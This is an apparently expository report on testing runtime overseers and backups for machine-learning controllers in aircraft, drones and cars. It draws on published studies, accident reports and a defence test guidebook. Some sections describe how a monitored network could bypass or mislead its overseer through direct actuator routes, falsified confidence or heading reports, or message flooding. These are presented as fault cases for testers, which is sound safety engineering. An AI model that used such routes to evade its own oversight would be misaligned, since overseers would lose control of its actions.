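Developers who use an unfamiliarity check assume that a network is usually right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), using three collections of small images and two types of network. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which gave 54 scenarios across the two types of network. Some sets showed new kinds of object. Others contained ordinary images with changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, or with tiny alterations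 designed to fool the network.

Guérin and colleagues knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Even with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would have rejected a correct answer four times out of five.

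The share of missed errors could be much larger in ordinary use, where unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one image in 100 shows a new kind of object, and the network is right on 95% of the rest. In 10,000 images it makes 100 errors on new objects and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the 495 errors on familiar objects, which are 83% of the total.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real overseers, and the ranking changed depending on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. They conclude that developers should judge an overseer by the errors it catches. This seems clearly right, and it takes little extra work because a team with labelled images already knows where the network is wrong. Leaving the network's own mistakes out of one overseer's training data raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average.

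The National Academies' 2025 report describes a more basic obstacle to testing the overseer on truly new objects. Once developers have collected examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the network on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can hold some examples back and measure how many the overseer detects, but this predicts future performance only if the objects held back are representative of those the system will meet later. The report finds that nobody can check this before deployment.

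The difficulty is that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If every car in the training images stood on its wheels, the network may have learned nothing that distinguishes an overturned car from an ordinary one. A team that had held back tractors and horses for testing would not discover this. The National Academies consider an overseer easier to test if it checks whether the system is within its permitted operating conditions, such as daylight and clear weather, because independent teams can collect examples of the conditions it should reject.

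### Recent measurements

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three overseers for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the normal approach. The second compares brightness and three other properties of the image with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with the values it produced when it was right.

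They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on about 20% of the images by a strict standard of accuracy. The table restates their results per 1,000 images and adds a comparison with an overseer that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Overseer | Errors caught, out of 202 | Correct results rejected, out of 798 | Errors that random rejection would catch |
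|---|---|---|---|
| Approach check | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Image check | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Internal check | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Together the overseers caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 39% of the correct results. Random rejection would have done almost as well. Only the internal check was much better than chance. Dario and colleagues say the overseers reject too many good results for safety-critical use, but they don't compare them with random rejection.

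They then corrupted the images with noise, fog, blur and excess brightness. With strong defocus blur, the image check missed no errors, but only because it rejected every image. With moderate blur imitating frosted glass, it caught 60 errors per 1,000 images and missed 327. With strong noise, the internal check caught 47 errors and missed 769. An average over all these conditions would be of little use to a test team, because it would depend mainly on how many images of each kind the team had included.

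*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for an overseer that checks a perception network against formal rules. The overseer raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 100 runs under harder conditions, the network failed its safety requirement 31 times, and the overseer gave a warning in 29 of those cases. The results are encouraging, but the samples are small. At 95% confidence, the overseer could raise false alarms in as many as 3% of ordinary runs and miss as many as 19% of failures.

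The two misses led to a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A test team can apply this rule because it knows which objects are pedestrians, but on the road the overseer would have to recognise pedestrians on its own.

Even an overseer that detects failures well can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) judged overseers for robots by a total penalty for failures and interventions. With the strongest robot control networks, none of the overseers had a lower penalty than never intervening. Five of the eight combinations of overseer and response ended up with settings that produced no alarms on new data. With deliberately weakened networks, one overseer reduced the penalty in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where the robot failed 34% of the time.

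Whether an overseer is worth using depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of failures and wrongly interrupts 10% of tasks that would have succeeded. If the robot would fail in ten tasks out of 1,000, the overseer intervenes 108 times, preventing nine failures and interrupting 99 good tasks. Intervening is then worthwhile only if a failure does more than 12 times as much harm as an intervention. If the robot would fail in 340 tasks, the overseer intervenes 372 times, preventing 306 failures and interrupting 66 good tasks, so a failure has to do only about 1.2 times as much harm.

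An aircraft running off a runway is far worse than 12 needless stops, so the result for robots isn't a reason to remove overseers from aircraft. But it suggests that each intervention should disrupt operation as little as possible. In *RESCUE*, replacing a full stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Cofer's SLOW command serves the same purpose.

### How the Air Force tested the F-16 system

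The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system oversees a human pilot rather than a machine-learning system, but its developers also had to deal with false interventions. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground while still in control of them, and 24 people died. Yet the developers gave a higher priority to preventing nuisance activations than to recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. A pilot flying low on purpose would have good reason to switch off a system that kept pulling the aircraft up.

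In the flight tests, pilots flew typical F-16 accident profiles to see whether the system would save the aircraft, and flew very low to see whether it would activate needlessly. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. The last flight was low enough for an engineer on board to see dirt rising from the desert floor, and the system did not activate needlessly.

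These figures are much stronger evidence about missed interventions than about false ones. If all 1,600 recoveries succeeded, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 530 would fail under the same conditions. But if the system had never activated needlessly in 141 hours, the team could conclude only, with the same confidence, that it does so less than once every 47 hours. Pilots can fly a dangerous dive whenever they want to test a recovery, but they have to wait for a false intervention to occur. Flying low helps because false interventions are most likely there.

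To work out what counts as a nuisance, the developers also used a version of the recovery that the pilot activates by hand. This suggests that an overseer can avoid both errors when pilots normally act before the automatic recovery has to. If pilots always pull up with at least two seconds to spare, and the automatic recovery needs to start only one second before it would be too late, the system can wait until a normal pilot would already have acted.

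A network may leave no such gap. If it often steers the aircraft close to the point where the backup must take over, any setting of the overseer will cause either needless stops or late ones. Developers could train the network to keep the aircraft further from that point, and the test team could then measure how well it does so.

### When the overseer needs machine learning

Conventional software can handle ground collision avoidance, which depends on the aircraft's motion and the shape of the ground. A self-driving car's overseer may also have to recognise pedestrians. If it uses ML to do this, engineers can't verify it in the usual way, and the test team again has to show that a network almost never fails. A second learned overseer checking the first would have the same problem.

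Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems whose overseers use no AI from those whose overseers depend on it. They warn especially against an overseer that relies on the ML component's picture of its surroundings. If the ML component misses a pedestrian, the overseer will check the planned route, find nobody in the way and approve it.

One reply is to give the overseer different sensors and a simpler task. An Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had detected her walking her bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. An overseer that treated her simply as an object to avoid might have braked in time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this kind of overseer, with a safety margin around every object, though they say it is hard to prove that it is more trustworthy.

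Different sensors can still fail together. Suppose the ML component and the overseer each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is so hard to see that both always fail, they will miss the same pedestrian at least 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that such errors are independent, although tests can show that they aren't.

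A team can also narrow the operating conditions. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose using several simple overseers, each for its own conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and a longer-range camera with speed control on motorways. The system then needs a component that identifies the current conditions, and the team has to test that component too, particularly where conditions change. A car that comes off a clear motorway into a queue could be using the wrong overseer for several seconds.

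Layered overseers reduce the testing problem the most. A learned overseer intervenes early and gently, and a simple emergency brake without ML acts if the learned overseer fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box on the road. The ML component recognises the box and plans to drive over it, but the emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A learned overseer could change lanes first, just in case. Since safety depends on the brake, the learned overseer only has to make emergency stops rare. A target of one failure in 1,000 would be enough for many purposes and is feasible to test.

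This works only for hazards that the simple brake can handle. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems had some success against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at junctions. For the taxiing aircraft, GPS and conventional image processing are enough to check its distance from the edge, but they won't necessarily detect a van on the runway. A developer who needs a learned overseer for that hazard has to test that overseer to the full safety target.

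### The limit set by the sensors

Wan and colleagues prove that an overseer needs sensors that can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, and their proof also gives a numerical limit. Consider an action that is safe in one state of the vehicle and unsafe in another. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable probability that the overseer certifies the action in the unsafe state. Let $\beta$, the lost usefulness, be the largest acceptable probability that it refuses the action in the safe state. The distinguishability $\delta$ measures how differently the sensors respond to the two states. It is 0 if the readings have the same probability distribution in both states and 1 if no reading could come from both.

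The overseer sees only the readings, so its probability of approving the action can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. It approves with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ in the safe state and at most $\alpha$ in the dangerous one, so $1-\beta \le \alpha+\delta$, or

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta \ge 1$$

Suppose the taxiing aircraft can safely continue at three metres from the edge but not at two. Its position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a metre, which makes $\delta$ about 0.68. If the overseer may approve the unsafe action only 1% of the time, then $\beta$ must be at least $1-0.01-0.68=0.31$, so it will needlessly refuse the safe action at least 31% of the time. Even the best possible overseer for this sensor would refuse the safe action 63% of the time, about twice this lower limit.

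Averaging four independent readings would halve the sensor's error and reduce the minimum to about 4%. But if the errors come from a tilted camera, all four readings will be wrong in the same way and averaging won't help. Wan and colleagues list other options. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that the vehicle can't reach the dangerous state, or the overseer can allow only actions that are safe in both states, such as slowing down.

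The theorem can also help check a test. If an overseer has very few missed and false interventions even though its sensors can barely distinguish safe states from dangerous ones, the test cases probably didn't include enough difficult states.

### A correct monitor on American Airlines flight 903

An overseer can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause danger. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an example from American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. A monitor checking one of the data links between the aircraft's electronic systems treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that the link was faulty. The aircraft had stalled several times and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument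 displays for a time while they were trying to recover.

Testing the monitor against its specification would not have found the problem. Given a roll rate of 41 degrees per second, the monitor would have triggered the reset and passed the test. The team also had to find out how often a reading above 40 means that the link is faulty. That required readings from real faults and from working links, including some from flights in which an aircraft had stalled or rolled violently.

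Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" to mean how well the property the overseer checks matches the event. They argue that engineers have to measure fidelity as a rate because it varies with circumstances. Proving that the software checks the property correctly doesn't establish that rate, so even a formally verified overseer needs statistical tests of how well the property matches the event.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the property that a monitor checks from the safety argument for the whole system. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed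 among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and should rarely cause a false alarm.

For flight 903, they doubt that a better monitor was possible. They suggest changing the data link instead, for example by adding checksums, which are extra digits that show whether data was corrupted in transit. A real but extreme roll rate would then have passed the check.

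## Testing the interfaces between the parts

An overseer and a backup can each pass all their own tests and still fail to stop an aircraft because a reading reaches the overseer late or a command never reaches the brakes. A paired system has five interfaces where this can happen: from the sensors to the overseer, from the ML component to the overseer, from the overseer to the switch, from the switch to the actuators (here, the brakes and steering), and from the backup to the ML component when control returns. Nearly all the tests of these interfaces are in addition to those a stand-alone system needs.

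### Late, stale and conflicting readings

When the taxiing aircraft is drifting at 0.87 metres per second, a late position reading can make the runway's edge seem further away than it is. If the safety limit allows 30 centimetres for this error, the overseer has to reject readings older than about a third of a second. A test team can check this by delaying the readings by increasing amounts and recording when the overseer stops using them.

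Stale data is harder to detect when messages keep arriving. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a typical check on an Airbus A340 that ran into fuel trouble in February 2005. The aircraft's warning computers treated a fuel computer as faulty if its data link went more than five seconds without refreshing. Five seconds is short for a tank that takes hours to drain, but a taxiing aircraft could drift more than four metres in that time. The check would also miss a sensor that repeats an old value on schedule. To test for this, the team has to freeze the value and keep sending messages.

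Two parts can also have different estimates of the current state even when every sensor works. If the camera image is 0.3 seconds older than the GPS reading, the two estimates of the drifting aircraft's position will differ by about 26 centimetres. An overseer that compares them may raise a false alarm, and a developer who widens the tolerance to prevent this may hide a real fault.

The A340 had a problem of this kind. Each fuel computer contained two processors that checked each other. When their clocks drifted out of step, the processors disagreed and the computer reported a fault. The AAIB found that crews could expect this fault message on about half their flights and normally responded by resetting the computer.

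A short test can easily miss clock drift. Two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by 9 milliseconds in a three-minute taxi run and by 1.8 seconds in ten hours. The test team should run the equipment for as long as it would run in service, or set the clocks apart on purpose.

### The no-bypass condition

The theorem of Wan and colleagues holds only if the ML component cannot bypass the overseer. If there is a probability $p$ that the ML component can reach the actuators directly, and a probability $q$ that it would then issue an unsafe command, unsafe commands reach the actuators with a probability of at least $pq$, however good the overseer is. Suppose a maintenance setting that disables the overseer is left on in one aircraft out of 1,000, and the network issues an unsafe command in one taxi run out of 100. Then at least one run in 100,000 has an unchecked unsafe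 command.

A team can test the interfaces by listing every route from the network's computer to the steering and brakes, including maintenance ports and shared memory, and trying to send a command along each. It should also send impossible values along the permitted route. The overseer in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, calculates where a vehicle could go under any command from a known set. A steering angle outside that set would invalidate the calculation.

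Even when every command goes through the overseer, the network can also bypass the check if the overseer relies on information from the network. For example, an overseer might skip its check when the network reports high confidence. A less obvious case is an overseer that uses the network's estimate of the aircraft's heading to predict its drift. If the network reports a heading error of zero when the nose is 10 degrees off, the overseer will predict no drift and approve a command that takes the aircraft off the runway.

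Wan and colleagues allow the overseer to use the network's suggestions to narrow the set of certified actions, because removing actions from a safe set can't make it unsafe. For example, the overseer could slow the aircraft whenever the network reports low confidence. The design must ensure that no message from the network can make the overseer certify an unsafe action.

The team can test this by recording the sensor readings from a taxi run and playing them to the overseer twice, once with the network's real messages and once with the most misleading messages the team can devise. The test fails if the misleading messages cause the overseer to permit any action that the sensor readings alone would not justify. The team should also flood the overseer with messages, since a network that can delay the check can do as much harm as one that can avoid it.

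The theorem assumes a single overseer between the ML component and the actuators. Wan and colleagues say the mathematics would need redoing for several overseers on separate channels. If one checked steering and another checked speed, each might approve a command that was safe only if the other command stayed the same. Testers would have to vary steering and speed together.

### When the backup doesn't run in time

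In SOTER, the overseer checks the vehicle at fixed intervals of length $\Delta$. It orders a switch to the backup if any sequence of possible commands could take the vehicle out of its safe region within $2\Delta$. The check covers two intervals because one may pass before the next check and the backup needs another to start working. At 5 metres per second, the check must cover one metre of travel if $\Delta$ is 0.1 seconds and five metres if it is 0.5 seconds.

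Desai and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the vehicle safe if the backup always runs on time. They then simulated a surveillance drone flying about 1,500 kilometres between random points in a city over 104 hours. The backup took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. Before each crash, the overseer had sent the command to switch, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough. If the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, nearly one handover in four failed.

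The result doesn't contradict the proof, because the computer broke one of the proof's assumptions. But it shows how much can depend on the interface between the overseer and the switch. A test that checked only whether the overseer gave the right order would have passed all 34 times.

Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs by fixed deadlines, would avoid these crashes, but they left that for later work. It would probably help a lot, but it is another piece of complicated software that the backup would depend on. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) had pointed out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even formally verified protection remains vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the processor and the software that connects programs. If the ML component and the backup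 share a computer and its operating system freezes, both stop, even if the backup's program has been proved correct.

In one study, researchers designed the hardware and software together so that protection no longer depended on the main processor and its operating system. They tested the design on a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright, and it tolerated the faults they deliberately introduced into the control software and operating system. They also applied the method to a heart pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an older model. The pendulum tests are good evidence that this separation can work, though a test team would have to repeat them on its own vehicle.

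Separate processors can still share a power supply or a cooling fan. The Department of Defense guidebook tells test teams to check that the paired system works with the power and cooling it will have. If a developer installs a larger network, the extra heat could slow a nearby processor that runs the overseer. The team should therefore test the backup with the network's computer at full load, in the hottest conditions the aircraft will meet, and again with that computer switched off.

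### The jolt at handover

A backup may need information from the controller it replaces. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors to correct steady drift, such as drift caused by a crosswind. If the backup starts with that total at zero, the steering may jump. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which a second unit takes over from a failed one and restores its internal state. The prototype detected the failure and completed the handover within 5 milliseconds, with a control cycle of 4 milliseconds and 256 bits of state to restore.

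An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves only 2.5 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so electronics needn't add much delay. The brakes may take far longer to act, so the test team should measure the delay from the overseer's order to the first braking force, not just to the moment the switch changes position.

If a bad sensor has corrupted the running total, restoring the old state also passes the error to the backup. A backup that only brakes has little need for the total and can start without it. A backup that has to keep steering should be tested with both a correct total and a corrupted one. In either case, the team should trigger handovers at awkward moments, such as when the steering is at full lock or the brakes are already on.

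### The A340 fuel emergency

The A340 incident shows how a fault in one part can disable the alarm meant to protect against it. The aircraft had two fuel computers, one in charge and one in reserve. The AAIB concluded that the computer in charge lost the outputs that sent warnings and controlled the pumps and valves. Fuel stopped moving automatically into the tanks that fed the engines. Almost eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel, with nearly 27 tonnes still on board. A second engine began to lose power 12 minutes after that, but it recovered when the crew opened valves connecting the tanks.

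The reserve computer should have taken over but didn't. The AAIB thinks this was probably because the computers compared their own health scores, and earlier faults may have given the reserve computer the lower score. A checking processor should also have shut down the computer in charge, but software errors prevented this.

The only remaining warning was the separate low-fuel alarm, which could reach the crew only if both fuel computers had failed. The reserve computer was still sending fuel quantities, so the warning computers counted it as working and ignored the alarm. The engines were together burning about 9,500 kilograms an hour, and the alarm would have triggered with 704 to 840 kilograms left in the first tank to empty. It could have given the crew about 18 to 21 minutes' warning before that tank ran dry.

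The alarm had its own source of data, but whether it reached the crew depended on the status of the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the failed takeover and the missing alarm to one mistake in the requirements for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy. Testing each computer against those requirements would not have exposed the mistake.

Bench tests after the flight found no faults in the fuel computers, the warning computers or the device that supplied the alarm signal. To find the problem, a team would have had to connect the parts and make one fail partially. If each fuel computer can be working, fully failed, or able to send data but not commands, the two computers have nine combinations of conditions. The separate alarm signal would have got through in only one of them, with both computers fully failed. A team could have found this in an afternoon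 by simulating low fuel in all nine.

The AAIB recommended that the separate signal always trigger the warning. Airbus used new wiring to connect the warning computers directly to the devices that supplied the signal, and changed the software so that either source could trigger the warning. This might cause more false alarms, but avoiding an engine failure is worth some unnecessary checks of the fuel gauge.

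### Switching back

In the original Simplex architecture, the ML component stayed off after a takeover until somebody turned it back on. This avoids repeated switching but can end the mission after one brief problem. The rule for automatic return needs to be stricter than the rule for takeover. Without a gap between the two, small errors in the position estimate of an aircraft near the boundary could switch control back and forth several times a second.

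SOTER returns control to the ML component only when the vehicle is in a "safer" region, where no command could make it unsafe within $2\Delta$. The backup must also be able to bring the vehicle into that region, or the ML component may never regain control. A backup that only brakes may be unable to do this. If it stops an aircraft 50 centimetres from the runway's edge, somebody may have to tow the aircraft away from the edge before the ML component can safely continue.

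In one drone test, the fast controller completed a course in 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The safe controller took 24 seconds, and SOTER took 14 by switching between them. During 104 hours of simulation, the fast controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. But Desai and colleagues used the same boundary for the safe controller's takeover and for returning control to the fast one. This guarantees the fast controller only one interval in control before the next takeover, so it does little to prevent repeated switching.

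Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, leave a wider gap. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, can brake at 1.6 metres per second each second, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 41 centimetres. That consists of 20 centimetres for braking, a safety margin of 20 and an allowance of 1 for gaps between the sensors. Control returns only when the distance is at least

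$$0.41 + 5\times 0.8\times 0.1 = 0.81 \text{ metres}$$

The extra 40 centimetres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps, so the network will keep control for at least a few steps. Another of their rules simulates the network's next decisions and returns control to the network if none of them would trigger the backup. Control can return earlier this way than under SOTER's assumption that the network might do anything, but the simulation has to use the same network that will take over.

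The network may have changed while the backup was in charge. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the network continues to propose commands during that time, and a training program penalises any that would have been unsafe. Over 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456 and controlled the rover for about two hours in total. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks from 1,000 starting positions without the backup. The original network would have triggered the backup in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. The retrained network would have triggered it in 8 and reached its target in 970.

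Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup switches off the insulin pump, but nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the backup has to act before an overdose. They deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs, and the retrained network never triggered it in the remaining 9,600.

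These are large improvements, but if the network is retrained during operation, the test team has not tested the version that regains control. Performance may also get worse before it gets better. After 20,000 of the rover's roughly 71,000 updates, the network triggered the backup less often than at the start, but it ran out of time in 49 runs instead of 35. The safety argument still holds after retraining if the overseer meets Wan and colleagues' conditions. I would still save the updates and install them only after testing, unless the vehicle could not continue without them.

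The choice of return rule can affect safety when handovers fail. Phan and colleagues say it doesn't, because the overseer can always call the backup again, but their argument assumes that every handover works. In the SOTER simulation many handovers failed, so a rule that caused twice as many handovers would have given the drone more chances to crash. Test teams should therefore count switches as well as accidents.

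### When a person is the backup

The Department of Defense guidebook lists attention, fatigue, response time and bias as things to test when a person operates the backup. The interface then includes whatever alerts the person to a problem and the time they need to understand it. If a safety pilot takes two seconds to brake, a taxiing aircraft travels 10 metres before braking starts and may drift 1.7 metres sideways.

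When the A340's automatic fuel system failed, the pilots had to act as the backup without knowing it had failed. The AAIB found them properly licensed, adequately rested and medically fit. They opened the fuel display six times in the six hours or so before the first engine stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds, and did not notice that fuel had stopped moving. The display did not mark the falling quantities as abnormal. To detect the problem, the pilots would have had to write down the amount in each tank and compare it with the previous check, which their procedures did not require.

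After the first engine stopped, about seven minutes passed before the crew looked at the fuel display again. They suspected a leak but did not discuss how much fuel was in the other tanks. They later tried to restart the engine at 38,000 feet, although the manual guaranteed a restart only up to 30,000. When they began moving fuel by hand, the arrows that normally showed the flow did not appear, and the crew took about six minutes to realise that the transfer was working.

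The AAIB thinks the crew's alertness was probably low when the first engine stopped, about 11 hours into the flight. A simulator test that starts with a fresh pilot who expects an emergency would give a much shorter response time. The team should introduce the fault without warning after hours of uneventful operation, and measure the time until the person takes the correct action, not just until they touch the controls. The test should also include false alarms at their ordinary rate, because people who see the same harmless message on half their flights will tend to dismiss it.

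To show with 95% confidence that people respond too late less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 surprise tests with no late response. It can't surprise the same person many times, so it would need a lot of people. A simple automatic brake is much easier to test, and where one can do the job, I would not use a person as the only backup.

### A fault-injection plan for the taxiing aircraft

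Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and checking how the system responds. The plan below assumes a speed of 5 metres per second, a heading error of 10 degrees and an overseer that checks ten times a second. Its limits are examples that a developer would replace with figures from the aircraft's safety argument. The team should first run each test on the real computers connected to a simulated aircraft, then repeat selected tests on an empty runway. The wheels must also stay on the runway in every run.

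| Injected fault | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Delay all position readings by half a second | The overseer rejects the old readings and orders HALT | The brakes begin to act within 0.5 seconds of the first missing reading |
| Freeze the GPS position but keep sending new messages | The overseer stops using GPS, and no other monitor restarts from the frozen position | The overseer's position estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres |
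| Set the sensor and overseer clocks 1.8 seconds apart | The overseer reports a fault before taxiing begins | The aircraft does not move |
| Make the network report full confidence and no heading error while it steers towards the edge | The overseer relies on its own sensors and orders HALT | The overseer permits no action that its own sensors do not justify |
| Send commands from the network's computer directly to the steering | The steering ignores them | The nose wheel does not move in any attempt |
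| Freeze the operating system on the network's computer | The overseer and backup keep running and stop the aircraft | The brakes begin to act within 0.5 seconds |
| Stop the overseer | The switch treats its silence as HALT | The brakes begin to act within 0.5 seconds |
| Block the brake command while the brake computer still reports that it is working | The overseer detects that the aircraft is not slowing, sounds an alarm and applies a separate brake | The separate brake acts within 1 second, whatever status the brake computer reports |
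| Order HALT with the steering at full lock | The backup brakes without a sudden change in steering | The tyres do not skid, and the stopping distance stays within the verified limit |
| Add small random errors to the position near the takeover boundary | The backup keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the return boundary | Control returns to the network no more than once a minute |
| If a pilot is the backup, sound the takeover alarm without warning after two quiet hours | The pilot brakes | The brakes begin to act within 2 seconds |

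## Testing the assembled system

A paired system can fail even when all its parts and interfaces work as specified. Suppose the overseer slows a taxiing aircraft that has drifted off the centreline. Braking tips the nose down, so the camera captures less of the line ahead and the network's estimate gets worse. The aircraft drifts further, and the overseer brakes harder. The aircraft stops on the runway, although the network would have corrected the original drift by itself. The camera, network, overseer and brakes could have passed their own tests, because none of those tests involved steering by camera while braking.

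### The guidebook's six items

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists six things that test teams need to verify when a design uses runtime assurance. Most require work on both the separate parts and the assembled system.

| What the team must verify | What it can test on separate parts | What it can test only on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can tell in real time when the ML component is dependable | Its sensor errors, its delay and its response to staged dangers | How often it misses the dangers that this version of the ML component causes |
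| Switching to the backup and back is timely, effective and reliable | The delay from the order to the first braking force, with a simple program in place of the network | Whether control switches back and forth while the real network steers |
| The backup performs the mission adequately when it takes over | Stopping distances from chosen speeds and headings | Which speeds and headings the network leaves it with, and how often |
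| The parts do not interact harmfully | Very little, though analysis can suggest what to look for | Nearly everything |
| A human backup can cope with attention, fatigue, response time and bias | Training and simple reaction times | Responses after hours of quiet running, with false alarms at their usual rate |
| The system works with the power and cooling it will have | The power use and heat of each computer | Temperatures and voltages with everything running in its real housing |

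Testing a part separately can establish what it does in a given situation, but not how often that situation will arise, because that depends on the ML component.

A brake-only backup may not satisfy the item on the backup, because a stopped aircraft is not performing its mission. A team using one would have to agree with the developer beforehand that a safe stop counts as adequate.

The guidebook also affects the order of the work. Engineers may have to test the ML component before they can build the overseer, for example to find out which inputs were rare in training. If they later retrain the network, they may have to start again.

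### The overseer's own testing demands

Zacharias (2021), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, gave a similar warning in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*. He wrote that systems that monitor for safety in real time "bring their own T&E [test and evaluation] demands", and added the phrase "homunculi all the way up". A homunculus is an imaginary little man inside the head who watches what the eyes see. Imagining him doesn't explain vision, because he would need a smaller man inside his own head.

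The warning is one line on a slide, given without evidence. It applies fully to an overseer that is itself a neural network, because that overseer needs an overseer too. But the chain ends once an overseer is simple enough to verify directly. For example, a program that compares a GPS position with a fixed limit doesn't need another program to watch it, although somebody still has to test the GPS.

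In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that current approaches assume engineers can develop and assure a monitor for much less than the complex function would cost. They doubt that this will be easy with machine learning. If the overseer has to weigh uncertain evidence, its decision rule may be so complex that the protective parts are at least as hard to assure as the ML component. They are more hopeful where engineers can specify the rule precisely.

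Fenn and colleagues also point out that even if the overseer and backup meet assurance Level A, current aviation practice still requires at least Level C for the ML component. There is no agreed way to show that a learned component has reached a given level. A developer can lower the ML component's required level this way only once, so another layer of protection would not lower it further. Engineers must also show that the overseer correctly detects every failure condition of the ML component under all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can.

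### Finding the cause of poor performance

Haugh and colleagues compare a system with several autonomous functions to a basketball team. The coach knows whether the team won, but can find it very hard to tell which players, and which of their habits, were responsible.

Suppose a developer improves two parts of the taxiing system at once. After a drift, the new network returns to the centreline more sharply. The new overseer predicts the aircraft's path further ahead. The test team then counts needless stops per 1,000 taxi runs, with these invented results:

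| | Old overseer | New overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 20 | 20 |
| New network | 20 | 60 |

The new network and the new overseer each work well with the old version of the other, but together they triple the number of needless stops. When the new network turns sharply towards the line, the new overseer predicts that the aircraft will cross it and run off the other side.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20 to 60 by counting stops, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 750 runs divided between the old pair and the new one. At three minutes a run, that is 37 hours. To show that the combination causes the rise, the team has to test all four pairings, which takes about 2,250 runs, or 113 hours. If the developer had changed all four parts of the system, there would be 16 combinations, compared with two versions of a stand-alone network.

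Good records can replace much of this counting. The team might find the cause of one needless stop in an hour if the log includes the network's proposed command, the overseer's predicted path, the limit that path crossed and the time of the switch. The team can also repeat the run in a simulator with the overseer turned off, to see whether the aircraft would have left the runway. This is a good reason to pay for the extra instruments that the guidebook says a paired system may need.

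Haugh and colleagues argue that testers also have to record what happens inside the learned component. Otherwise they can't tell whether a fault lay in its perception, its reasoning or its choice of action, and diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst". That problem exists with or without a backup, but a paired system has a second estimate of the aircraft's position on every run, which helps to show when the network was wrong. The guidebook is right that pairing adds possible causes, but a paired system with good logs may be easier to diagnose than a single network with poor ones.

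### When further training makes the overseer less useful

Engineers can't reliably calculate the system's accident rate by testing the ML component and the overseer separately and multiplying the results. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". The overseer's failure rate depends on which dangerous situations the ML component causes, and training changes those situations. Suppose the ML component causes a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, and the overseer fails in one out of 1,000 of them. Multiplying gives one accident every million hours, but further training could change the overseer's failure rate and make that estimate wrong.

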